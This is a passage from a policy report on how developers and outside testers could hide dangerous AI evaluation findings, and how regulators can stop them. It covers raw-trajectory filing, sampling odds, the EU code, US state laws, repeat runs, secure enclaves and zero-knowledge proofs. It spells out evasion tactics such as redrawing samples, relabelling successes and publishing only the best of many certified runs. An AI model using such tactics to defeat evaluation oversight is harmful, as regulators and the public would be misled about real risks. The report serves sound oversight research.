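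A developer that sees the results first learns what there is to hide while the regulator still knows nothing. Once the regulator has them, bribing the tester can no longer hide them. Developers have good reasons to read a draft report, such as correcting mistakes and flagging confidential information, but they can do this after the regulator has the raw results. The regulator can then see what was changed in the final report.

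When raw results go to the regulator first, it no longer has to pay the tester to hand over a finding, but it still has to pay the tester to look for one. In the earlier example, skipping the test was worth $1.5 million to the tester. A regulator with complete records could offer a $1.5 million fee, payable only if the records show the planned runs, and no reward for findings. On average, this costs the same as the earlier $1.1 million fee plus a $2 million reward paid one time in five. However, without a reward, the tester would have less reason to try hard.

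The regulator must also choose between a live copy and a sealed deposit. A live copy sends the regulator the results of each run as testing proceeds, so it can see a finding while there is still time to delay a launch. A sealed deposit is an encrypted copy held by an independent custodian, which the regulator opens only on agreed grounds, such as a whistleblower's complaint, a serious incident or a random check. The tester can't destroy the deposit, but any finding it doesn't report stays hidden from the regulator until the deposit is opened.

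The earlier formula shows how often somebody needs to check the deposits. With the same penalties, the $5 million reward needed to prevent silence falls by $700,000 for every ten percentage points added to the chance of discovery. If the regulator opened one deposit in four and always found what was hidden there, it would still need to offer $3.25 million.

The table sets out what each choice prevents.

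| Filing choice | Suppression it prevents | Suppression it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data instead of a summary | Omitting runs, settings or scores from the report | Deleting runs before filing |
| All trajectories instead of a sample | Hiding a rare behaviour among runs that the regulator never receives | Running revealing tests off the record |
| Tester sends instead of developer | Editing or blocking by the developer | Omission by a bribed tester |
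| Regulator receives results before the developer | Deals made after a finding | Agreements not to look |
| Live copy | Destroying or rewriting a run afterwards | Half-hearted testing |
| Sealed deposit | Destroying a run afterwards | Silence, if nobody opens the deposit |

### How much a sample can catch

Suppose 2% of the trajectories in a test show the damaging behaviour. If the regulator reads five trajectories chosen at random, the chance that none shows it is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the regulator has only a 9.6% chance of seeing the behaviour. In general, if a share p of trajectories show the behaviour and the regulator reads n of them at random, its chance of seeing at least one that does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

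| Share showing the behaviour | Chance that five samples include it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.0% | 1,497 |
| 2% | 9.6% | 149 |
| 10% | 41.0% | 29 |
| 50% | 96.9% | 5 |

The last column is calculated for a very large batch. If the test had only 500 runs and 10 were damaging, 129 samples would be enough, because each harmless run the regulator reads raises the share of damaging runs among those left.

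Taking five samples from each of several tests raises the chance of catching the behaviour, but only if it appears across the tests. With 20 tests and a 2% rate in each, the 100 samples would include at least one damaging trajectory 87% of the time. If the behaviour appeared in only one test, the chance would still be 9.6%.

A regulator may not need a 95% chance of catching suppression to deter it. In the running example, a 72% chance makes silence unprofitable without any reward, and the regulator can get that by reading 63 trajectories. If it reads five, the reward would still have to be about $4.3 million. These figures are conservative, because a regulator that reads the damaging trajectory also learns of the danger, so the developer loses the benefit it paid for. A regulator with weaker penalties than those assumed here would have to read more trajectories.

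None of this works if the developer draws the sample. It could draw five trajectories, read them, and draw again if it disliked any. At a 2% rate, it would get a clean set 99.1% of the time with at most one redraw. Every trajectory it filed would be authentic, so nobody reading them could tell there had been an earlier draw. The tester shouldn't draw the sample either, since it would be the other party to any side deal.

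In a sound draw, the tester first numbers every run and gives outside parties the log's fingerprint. The regulator then picks run numbers that nobody could have predicted, for example by using a formula based on the next public lottery result. The tester hands over those runs, and the regulator checks each one against the fingerprint.

The draw also has to include every run that started. Otherwise a tester could label its 10 successful attacks as technical faults, and they would never be selected. Better still, the regulator could read all the excluded and abandoned runs (47 in the earlier illustration) and sample the rest.

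### What the EU code asks developers to send

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. If developers of the most capable models sign its safety chapter, they agree to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

Measure 7.3 of the code specifies most of the evidence this report must contain. The developer must include all results of evaluations relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and describe the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation. It must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a "sufficiently large number" more if the AI Office asks.

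The stated purpose of the samples is to help others interpret the results. Five are probably enough to show what a test was like, but far too few to reveal whether someone hid a rare result. The measure also doesn't specify who draws the samples, though presumably the developer does, since it writes the report. The AI Office could ask for 149 more and choose the run numbers itself. The measure doesn't forbid this, but it doesn't expressly give the office the right to choose which runs are sampled.

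Another sentence in the same measure may do more to prevent suppression. It requires the developer to provide any trajectory that materially informs the understanding of a risk, whether or not it comes up in the random sample. A developer that has made a side deal would still leave such a trajectory out, but it would be breaking a specific commitment and could not defend itself by claiming that the random draw had missed it.

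Measure 7.3 also requires the developer to describe the access and resources that outside testers received. Alternatively, the testers can send this information directly to the AI Office, by arrangement with the developer, when the developer files its own report. This is useful because a tester could then report that it had four days instead of five, or a small computing budget, without the developer rewording it. But the option covers only access and resources, not the tester's findings or trajectories.

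Measure 7.4 requires the developer to include "any available reports" from outside testers. If a tester has only briefed the developer by telephone, there may be no report to include. The measure also makes an exception for existing confidentiality obligations. That exception should not help a developer that could waive its own contract terms, but the measure doesn't make this clear. The developer must also explain why it chose a tester, or justify not having used one.

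The code's privacy rule makes it harder for developers to supply raw records from outside tests. Developers promise not to store or analyse testers' inputs and outputs without permission, so a developer that keeps this promise may have no trajectories from those tests to sample. The AI Office would then see them only if the tester agreed to supply them.

Developers normally have to file the Model Report by the time they put a model on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. However, a developer can file up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and receives an interim report straight away. The interim report has to explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable, but it doesn't have to include the test results. The office could therefore receive the results three weeks after launch, too late to prevent any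 harm the model caused before then.

The code's record-keeping rules don't require trajectories either. Under Measure 10.1, developers must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market, and provide it on request. A separate rule requires them to keep information about serious incidents for at least five years. The code mentions securely giving the AI Office evaluation data and code, but only as one of several ways to show that a test is reproducible.

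The European Commission's code gives more protection to outside researchers who test a model after its release. Developers promise not to retaliate against these researchers for publishing findings, as long as the researchers follow certain rules, such as using the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. The part of the code that covers outside tests for the Model Report sets no similar limit.

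### What the Commission can demand

Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, whether or not they signed the code. Article 91 lets it request the documentation the Act requires and any additional information it needs to assess compliance, which could include complete trajectories. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or other technical means. It can do this when the information it requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks.

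Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can do so for incomplete or misleading answers to its requests, as well as for breaches of the developer's main duties. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. In the earlier example, the developer had $50 million to gain and a 40% risk of detection. A $125 million penalty would cost it $50 million on average, making every side deal unprofitable even without a reward for the tester.

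Fines on that scale would deter the developer more than any filing rule, but only if the Commission had a good chance of discovering the deal. The information requests go to the developer, not to the outside tester. If the developer kept no copy of an outside test and the tester deleted its copy, the developer could truthfully say it had nothing to send. The AI Office also has to know what to ask for. Direct filing would give the office the records before it had any reason for suspicion.

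### What US state laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The law also requires transparency reports, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes as identical to New York's. Large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

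A developer can redact its transparency report to protect trade secrets or security, but it must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. The retention requirement doesn't cover trajectories that were never in the report, which is where a suppressed finding would be.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the thinking behind SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. The report says New York and Illinois (SB 315) have similar frameworks. But a public body that receives only summaries can't verify much without asking the company for more.

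California's AB 1405 does more to preserve the underlying records. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires a registered auditor to give the audited company a report with the results and any documentation needed to show their basis. The auditor must keep both for at least 10 years. It must also disclose material gaps in the evidence or access it had. This disclosure would make it harder to present a restricted test as a thorough one.

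The report goes to the audited company, not to the state. The state can obtain information from the auditor after someone reports a violation, and it can then remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not stop employees from reporting violations or retaliate against those who do, so a bribed auditor would risk exposure by its own staff. But an auditor that had excluded 25 awkward runs could argue that it had no duty to keep them because it didn't need them to show the basis of its results.

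AB 1405 may not apply to many tests of dangerous capabilities. It covers audits of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer followed its published safety framework might qualify, but a separate test of whether its model can help build a weapon probably would not. The ban on unregistered auditors also doesn't begin until January 2029.

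The final version of the law restricts favours less than an earlier draft did. The draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so a developer could hire a discreet auditor soon afterwards. Tirole expected side deals to take forms like this.

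SB 813, the companion law, creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organizations. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), each must send the state an annual report on its methods and any changes to the information in its application, along with relevant changes to its governance or funding. The law does not require the report to include test results, and it does not require developers to hire these organizations.

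One of the law's criteria for approval could conflict with the collusion-proof reward. Under it, an organization "shall not accept terms which condition any payment" on the results of its assessment. Read literally, this would also stop a regulator from rewarding an auditor for an adverse finding. A court might apply the ban only to money from the company under assessment, because the sentence begins with payment from that company.

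California may go further. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that an executive order of 18 September 2026 brought some deadlines in both laws forward by about a year. The governor also asked a group of experts to recommend, by November, whether evaluators should work inside companies that develop the most powerful systems. Evaluators there could see results as they appeared, but they would still need a way to send them out.

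New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 it does not yet require anything. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described an earlier version, which the governor signed in December 2025. That version included an annual independent audit and gave state officials access to unredacted versions of the developer's safety documents. These provisions would not have given the state trajectories either, but they would have given it more to check than a public summary does.

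New York's governor signed a revised version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill repealed and replaced the whole article, as shown in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. None of the ten section headings the Senate lists for the new article mentions audits.

The new article might allow the state to require fuller filing. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer can't operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office" that oversees the law. The office might try to use this wording to ask for test records. But the developer must also renew the statement whenever ownership of the model changes,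 which suggests that legislators mainly wanted to know who was responsible for the model.

New York's penalties are much smaller than the EU's. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. In the earlier example, where destroying records costs the tester $200,000 and the regulator detects it 40% of the time, reducing the developer's penalty from $10 million to $1 million raises the reward needed from $2 million to $3.8 million. Even that figure assumes that New York would treat hiding a test result as a violation.

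### Objections to filing raw results

Developers can object that trajectories contain trade secrets. The most sensitive part is often the model's intermediate reasoning, which a competitor could use to train its own model. But developers that sign the EU code already agree to share secrets with the AI Office, including an unredacted Model Report and, on request, a detailed description of the model's architecture. Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the authorities to keep such information confidential. Sending trajectories as well would give the authorities more secret material, but not for the first time. A US state would need to ensure that its public-records law didn't let competitors obtain the files.

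Testers' private tasks need protection as well, so the regulator must not pass the trajectories back to the developer as a matter of routine.

Hazardous content is harder to deal with, because a regulator that collected every trajectory from every biological and cyber test would hold the most dangerous outputs of all the leading models in one place. Spies and criminals would want to steal them. For these tests, a sealed deposit is safer than a live copy. Two independent bodies could each hold part of the key, and specialists with security clearance could read the sampled runs on a computer with no internet connection.

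Sealing results in a deposit delays the regulator's discovery of a danger, so the tester should still report adverse findings immediately. The deposit is there to catch a tester who doesn't. The regulator must keep opening deposits at random even when it suspects nothing, because a tester who keeps quiet about a finding will seldom arouse suspicion.

Regulators may also lack the staff to read what they receive. When the Commission published the code in 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. Their statement, which introduces the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also recommended higher pay and faster hiring, like those at the UK's AI Security Institute. The experts had assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would fall under the strictest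 rules.

The reading is manageable with numbers like these. Suppose 10 developers each release two models a year and each model undergoes 20 relevant evaluations, or 400 evaluations a year. If a trajectory takes 15 minutes to read, the yearly workload would be roughly as follows.

| Trajectories read per evaluation | Total per year | Hours | Full-time staff, at 1,600 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
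| 5 | 2,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
| 63 | 25,200 | 6,300 | 3.9 |
| 149 | 59,600 | 14,900 | 9.3 |

Fifteen minutes is enough to review a question and answer about biology, but not a hacking attempt that runs to 2 million tokens. The regulator would need software to find the important passages in long trajectories, and would have to test how often the software missed them. The regulator could also read more from the tests where a hidden finding would matter most. If it read none of the files, testers would soon notice, and the files would deter them no more than the registers in Udaipur deterred nurses.

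The most serious objection is that developers might test less. A regulator can act on any result it holds, and people who sue the developer may be able to obtain that result too. Suppose a voluntary test has a 20% chance of producing a finding that would cost the developer $10 million if the regulator saw it. Requiring the developer to file the result adds $2 million to the expected cost of running the test. The developer would skip the test unless it expected to learn something worth more than that.

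The main remedy is to require the important tests, so that skipping one is a violation. The EU code does this in part by committing developers to evaluate a model before they put it on the market. It also gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. But a required test can still be weak. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned on Jefferson Public Radio that organizations tend to do the minimum when they do an assessment only to meet a legal requirement.

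Regulators could apply less strict rules to exploratory tests, since nobody can list in advance everything a developer should look for. The developer might place those results in a sealed deposit that the regulator could open only after a serious incident or on evidence of wrongdoing. Developers would then have less reason to avoid exploratory tests, but they could also call an awkward test exploratory to keep its results sealed. Requiring them to label each test before its first run would make that harder.

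Courts can also give developers a reason to test. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met a state-recognized standard is relevant to the case, though not conclusive. A careful developer can benefit from having a record of its testing, while one that skipped an obvious test might have to explain why.

It is unclear how much a filing rule would discourage testing. When the reform in Gujarat made audits far more likely to expose factories, the share that filed no audit barely changed, but those audits were compulsory. Most AI testing in the United States is voluntary, so a state that demanded raw results without requiring the tests could expect fewer tests.

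## Repeating or certifying a test run

A regulator with its own copy of every trajectory still needs to know that the trajectories are genuine. A tester and developer who collude could submit runs of a safer model or fabricate runs. To check, the regulator can have someone else repeat the test. It can also ask for certification, in which secure hardware or a mathematical proof shows which model produced a result.

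### What to keep for a repeat

Repeating a test run is a fair check only if the repeat uses the same model under the same conditions. The tester and developer therefore have to preserve everything that could change the score.

| Item to keep | Usual holder | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that training produced | Developer | A different version answers |
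| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) and filters | Developer | The model refuses more or fewer requests |
| Tools and the software that connects them | Tester | The model can't take a step it took before |
| Task environment, such as a simulated network | Tester | A software update closes the security hole |
| Sampling settings and token budget | Tester | The model answers more cautiously or stops sooner |
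| Scoring code | Tester | The same trajectory gets a different score |
| Hardware type and number format | Developer | Rounding differs, and so may the answers |

The weights matter most for repeating a test run, but the developer may have no reason to keep a checkpoint it never released. A regulator could require the developer to keep the weights and file a hash of them before the test begins.

### Why the same input can give different answers

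Even if nothing is missing, a model can answer the same question differently each time. This is partly by design. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks at random among the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token. The tester can also save the seed, the number the software uses to generate its random choices.

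Saving the seed isn't enough to repeat a run exactly, because computers round numbers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in a common 16-bit format, where the last digit of the result depends on the order of the additions. That order can depend on how many requests the server is processing together. In a 2025 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab called this varying load the main reason for inconsistent answers.

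A tiny rounding error can change which token a model chooses when two are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On other hardware settings, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model chose a different word and continued from there. The researchers tried 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, all at temperature zero. One small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation across them of 9 percentage points on a mathematics competition, but only 1 point on a set of 500 problems. Using 32-bit numbers removed the variation in the competition scores and nearly all of it on the larger set.

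Differences grow when a model works through a long task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 setups of AI coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems. The gap between a setup's best and worst score ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove it. In two runs at temperature zero, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. In one run, the agent then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

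Developers can make a model repeat its output exactly, but doing so can slow the server. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured a server handling 11 requests at once. When one request needed a repeatable answer, the usual method slowed all 11, and total output fell by 56%. Their alternative generates tokens at normal speed, rechecks them in a fixed order of calculation, and redoes any that differ. More than half of requests had no tokens to redo, and requests that don't need repeatable answers can skip the check.

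If a test run could be repeated exactly, a regulator could check a single trajectory without statistics. Someone with the weights would feed the model the recorded prompts and tool results and see whether it produced the recorded words. If the tester had invented a harmless answer, it would almost certainly not match. Checking existing tokens also typically takes 10 to 100 times less compute than generating them, according to Gond and colleagues. However, the developer would have to run the original test in this repeatable mode, which most developers probably don't do today, and otherwise a regulator has to compare scores.

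### How far apart two honest scores can be

Suppose a model succeeds at 30% of all hacking tasks of a certain kind. Two testers each draw 200 tasks at random, run each task once and report honestly. If *p* is the true success rate and *n* the number of tasks, their scores will differ by less than the following amount 95% of the time:

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

The range is about 9 percentage points with 200 tasks. With 2,000 tasks it falls to 2.8, because having ten times as many tasks divides the range by √10, or about three.

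Suppose a rule delays any model that scores 25% or more. A tester measures 30% on 200 tasks, relabels 12 of the 60 successes as failures, and reports 24%. An honest repeat would probably score about 30%, but a 6-point gap is well within the range expected from chance. On 2,000 tasks, the same gap would be more than twice the largest expected from chance.

The table shows how often a regulator would notice a tester taking 6 points off whatever it measures, if the regulator flagged every gap outside the 95% range.

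| Tasks in each test | Range from chance, in points | Chance of flagging a 6-point reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.0 | 26% |
| 500 | 5.7 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 83% |
| 2,000 | 2.8 | 99% |

A regulator worried only about understated danger can ignore reports that score above the repeat. With 200 tasks, it could then flag any report at least 7.5 points below the repeat, which would raise the chance of catching the reduction to 37%.

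In the running example, the required reward was $5 million when silence carried no risk of discovery. A 26% chance of being caught lowers it to about $3.2 million. Even this reduction assumes that the regulator can penalize the tester for a flagged gap, which would be unfair because one in 20 honest testers would also produce such a gap. A large gap is a good reason to read the tester's files, which may prove what happened.

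### Repeating the same tasks

The regulator can narrow the range by repeating the tester's own tasks instead of drawing new ones. Scores on two different sets of tasks differ partly because one set happens to be easier. Repeating the same set removes this variation, so the score can change only on tasks that the model solves on some runs but not others.

Suppose the model always solves 40 of the 200 tasks, never solves 120, and has an even chance of solving each of the other 40. Its average score is still 30%, but two honest runs would differ by less than 4.4 points 95% of the time. The regulator would flag the 6-point reduction 77% of the time, compared with 26% for fresh tasks.

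Real tests show the same pattern. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested averaged 31.4% on the 500 problems. Its scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 point across runs on the same problems, compared with about 2.1 points if each run had used freshly drawn problems. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated another coding test five times. The agent passed 15 of the 32 test points every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

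A regulator can also compare the results task by task. If the tester reported failure on a task that the model solves in every repeat, that result alone is suspicious. But a careful, dishonest tester would relabel successes on tasks that the model solves only some of the time, where a different result looks natural.

If the regulator needs more precision, it can repeat the whole set several times. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical variation they observed, reliably detecting a 5-point difference takes two runs of each agent, a 2-point difference takes about nine, and a 1-point difference takes 36. A regulator looking for hidden dangers can probably ignore a 1-point difference unless the score is very close to a legal threshold.

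A developer that saw the questions in the first test could train on them or block them with a filter before the same tasks are repeated. The regulator therefore needs to know that the weights and filters haven't changed. It should also choose which tasks to repeat only after the tester has committed to its results, and have them repeated by someone who doesn't depend on the developer for business, like the engineering colleges in Gujarat.

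### What ten attempts can settle

Some tests are too expensive to run hundreds of times. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported results on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps per attempt.

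Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% interval), so an honest repeat could easily produce one success or five. In May, the institute tested a newer version of the model, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The newer version may well be better, and it also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before. But if both versions had a true success rate of 45% on "The Last Ones", their results would differ by at least three successes about 26% of the time.

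Measuring a 30% rate to within 5 points would take about 320 attempts. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so 320 attempts could use 32 billion tokens. The average number of steps completed gives a regulator more information per attempt because it also counts partial progress.

Ten attempts are much better at exposing a false claim that the model can't complete the attack at all. If the true success rate is 30% and a tester reports no successes, ten honest repeats have a 97% chance of producing at least one. At a true rate of 7%, the chance is only 52%. A success in the repeat would alert the regulator to the danger, but it wouldn't prove that the first tester lied. An honest tester would see no successes in ten attempts about 3% of the time if the true rate were 30%, and about 48% of the time if it were 7%.

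Testers can reset a simulated network, but a test on the live internet is harder to repeat because websites change, owners fix security holes, and the model's first visit may have altered something. The tester can record all the network traffic, which lets a regulator rescore the original run even if nobody can repeat it.

Trials with human participants are slower still. One might compare how well novices perform a laboratory task with and without a model's help. It would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in their success rate from 10% to 20%. The same people can't repeat it, because they have already practised the task. A regulator would do better to send an observer to the original trial and collect each participant's results as they come in.

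A regulator that repeats a test also still relies on the developer to supply the model. If the developer supplied a tamer version both times, the two scores would agree, but both would be wrong.

### Certifying a run with secure hardware

Secure hardware can show which version the developer supplied. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter what runs inside. It can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code and data it ran. The chip signs this statement with a secret key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer, which vouches that the chip is genuine.

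Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for running AI tests this way:

1. **Loading.** The tester and regulator agree on the test code and questions. The enclave starts from a published software image and attests to it, together with a newly created encryption key. The developer and tester check this attestation, then use the key to send in the model and the test. Neither can see what the other sent.
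2. **Running.** The enclave decrypts both, computes their hashes, and runs the test in a sandbox, a walled-off area from which the test code and model can't interfere with the rest of the enclave.
3. **Signing.** The test produces one overall score. The enclave signs it together with the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.
4. **Publishing.** The signed result goes into a public log. If the developer later serves the model from an enclave as well, users can check that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

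The procedure would stop a tester from swapping in easier questions after the regulator had approved the test. It would also expose a developer that tested one model and sold another, if someone compared the hashes. But the enclave signs only an overall score, so a regulator looking for hidden findings would also need the enclave to encrypt each trajectory for the regulator and sign its hash.

Schnabl and colleagues tried their design on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, using 500 prompts from each of three tests covering general knowledge, summarizing and toxic conversations. The enclaves they rented from Amazon had no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models, so they compressed the model to fit. The compressed model's accuracy on the knowledge test was 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU.

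The enclave was roughly 100 times slower than the GPU, producing 1.84 tokens a second instead of 202. At that speed, a hacking attempt of 2 million tokens would take almost 13 days. The paper reports that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as running the trained model on a GPU, but its price table lists $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches the price of ordinary processors without an enclave. The researchers attributed most of the cost to the lack of GPUs and expected an overhead as small as fivefold on GPUs that support enclaves.

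Newer measurements show much lower overhead than that estimate. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that requests took about 21% longer in secure mode for one model and 27% to 30% longer for another. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports overhead of under 7% for a Llama model the size of the one Schnabl and colleagues used, and almost none for one nearly nine times as large. The figures vary with the model and the measure used, but speed is no longer a strong objection for models that fit on one GPU.

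The largest models don't fit on one GPU. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described the lack of support for using several GPUs together as the central limitation. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that also encrypts the links between GPUs. Models that run across many separate machines remain a problem for future work.

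### A test of a commercial model

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first use of an enclave to keep both a company's commercial model and another organization's test secret. The team, many of whom work for Google, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished safety questions from MLCommons, an industry group that creates AI tests. AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, ran the test with them. A separate test with Singapore's AI safety institute used another private set of questions.

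The enclave kept Google from seeing the questions and AVERI from seeing the weights. Such a setup would remove one of the main reasons for zero data retention, since testers could let an encrypted record be kept without showing the developer their questions. The software also lets the parties choose who receives the results, so in principle the results could go directly to a regulator.

The pilot had several gaps as a defence against side deals. The enclave is supposed to run only code that both sides have approved, but Google's code for running the model included proprietary parts that AVERI could not inspect. AVERI accepted this because replacing those parts would have taken too much work. AVERI's staff also judged the model's answers themselves, so the attestation did not cover the scoring.

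Google had too many roles for a regulator to rely on the result alone. It built the model, owned the cloud computers, and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires more trust in Google. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and chip manufacturer collude, but here the cloud provider was also the developer. Under Cont's analysis, the evidence must be something the tester and developer can't forge together, so a regulator would want a different company to host the enclave and someone independent to verify the attestation.

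Enclaves can also fail. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on them and suggest running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that a forger would have to defeat more than one. But any one broken enclave could then leak the model or the questions.

Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review, not the speed of the hardware. A tester given four or five days with a model couldn't arrange both from scratch, but the regulator could approve a standard enclave setup in advance and require developers to support it.

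### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone performed a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. The developer first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, so it can't change them later. For each answer, it then produces a proof that the committed model gave that answer to that question. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that anyone can check such a proof in milliseconds to seconds without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer.

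Producing the proof takes far longer than checking it, because the proof has to account for every intermediate number in the model's calculation. Xia and colleagues list a system called zkLLM, which took about 13 minutes to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). At that rate, proving a hacking attempt of 2 million tokens would take about nine days.

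Proving times are falling quickly. In April 2026, Bicakci considered these proofs prohibitively slow for models with tens of billions of parameters (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, 2026). By November, *Sable* (2026) reported proofs for a model with about 32 billion parameters that were 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM's, partly because of a faster GPU. *Sable* doesn't yet hide the weights. It cites another new system, FlashProve, that does hide them at a similar speed, though only for texts of 1,024 tokens.

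Based on *Sable*'s figures, proving takes about 0.015 to 0.025 seconds per token. The 502 runs in the earlier log example used about 1 billion tokens, so proving all of them would take one GPU six to nine months. A hundred GPUs could finish in a few days. The largest models and long attempts would take longer than this estimate, because some of the work grows faster than the length of the text. A regulator could avoid most of the computation by asking for proofs of only a random sample of answers, chosen after the developer had committed to them all.

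*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method. Its software records the whole calculation in a few milliseconds, then discloses only the values along one path through the network for checking. A proof takes about 12 milliseconds to verify, but it covers much less of the calculation and reveals the weights along that path.

In AI testing, a zero-knowledge proof hides the model's weights from the regulator, but the developer sees the tester's questions because it has to run the model on them to produce the proof. Enclaves don't have this disadvantage.

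Proofs of a model's answers also don't cover its tools. In a hacking test, the model might send a command and receive a reply from a simulated network. If the tester invented a reply showing that the attack had failed, the developer could still prove that the model's response to it was genuine. An enclave has the same weakness unless the simulated network runs inside it too.

| Method | What the regulator can confirm | Whom or what it must trust | Main cost |
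|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat test | The reported score is plausible | Whoever repeats the test, and the developer to supply the same model | A second test, with enough tasks to be useful |
| Attestation | Which model and code produced the result | The chip manufacturer and whoever verifies the signature | Up to about 30% more time per request on one GPU, plus code review |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model produced the answer | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof | Months of GPU time for a large agentic test |

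Attestation looks best for routine question-and-answer tests. Repeating a test is more useful for checking the tester's methods, especially if the second team can choose some of its own settings. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth considering when the regulator doesn't trust any available hardware.

### Genuine runs of a poor test

Neither repeating nor certifying a test shows that it was well chosen. A tester could leave out the most dangerous tasks, and an enclave would still sign the reassuring score. Bicakci makes a similar point about grant applications, where attestation can prove that an agency used the approved model and rules, but not that the decision was good.

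Repeating a test with the same settings does not reveal weak elicitation. If a tester set too small a token budget, anyone who repeated the test with that budget would also get a low score, and the matching results would make a weak test look reliable. A second team should therefore repeat some runs with the original settings to check whether the tester was honest, and then try harder to elicit the model's abilities to check whether the tester made enough effort.

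A developer or tester can also hide whole runs. Trask and colleagues cite research finding that one leading AI company privately tested 27 versions of a model on a public ranking site and published only the best. A developer could do something similar in safety tests with a single model, without altering any result. Suppose the model's true success rate at hacking tasks is 30%, and the developer and tester secretly run 20 certified tests, each with 200 newly drawn tasks. The lowest score would average about 24%, matching the dishonest report in the earlier example, but with a genuine attestation.

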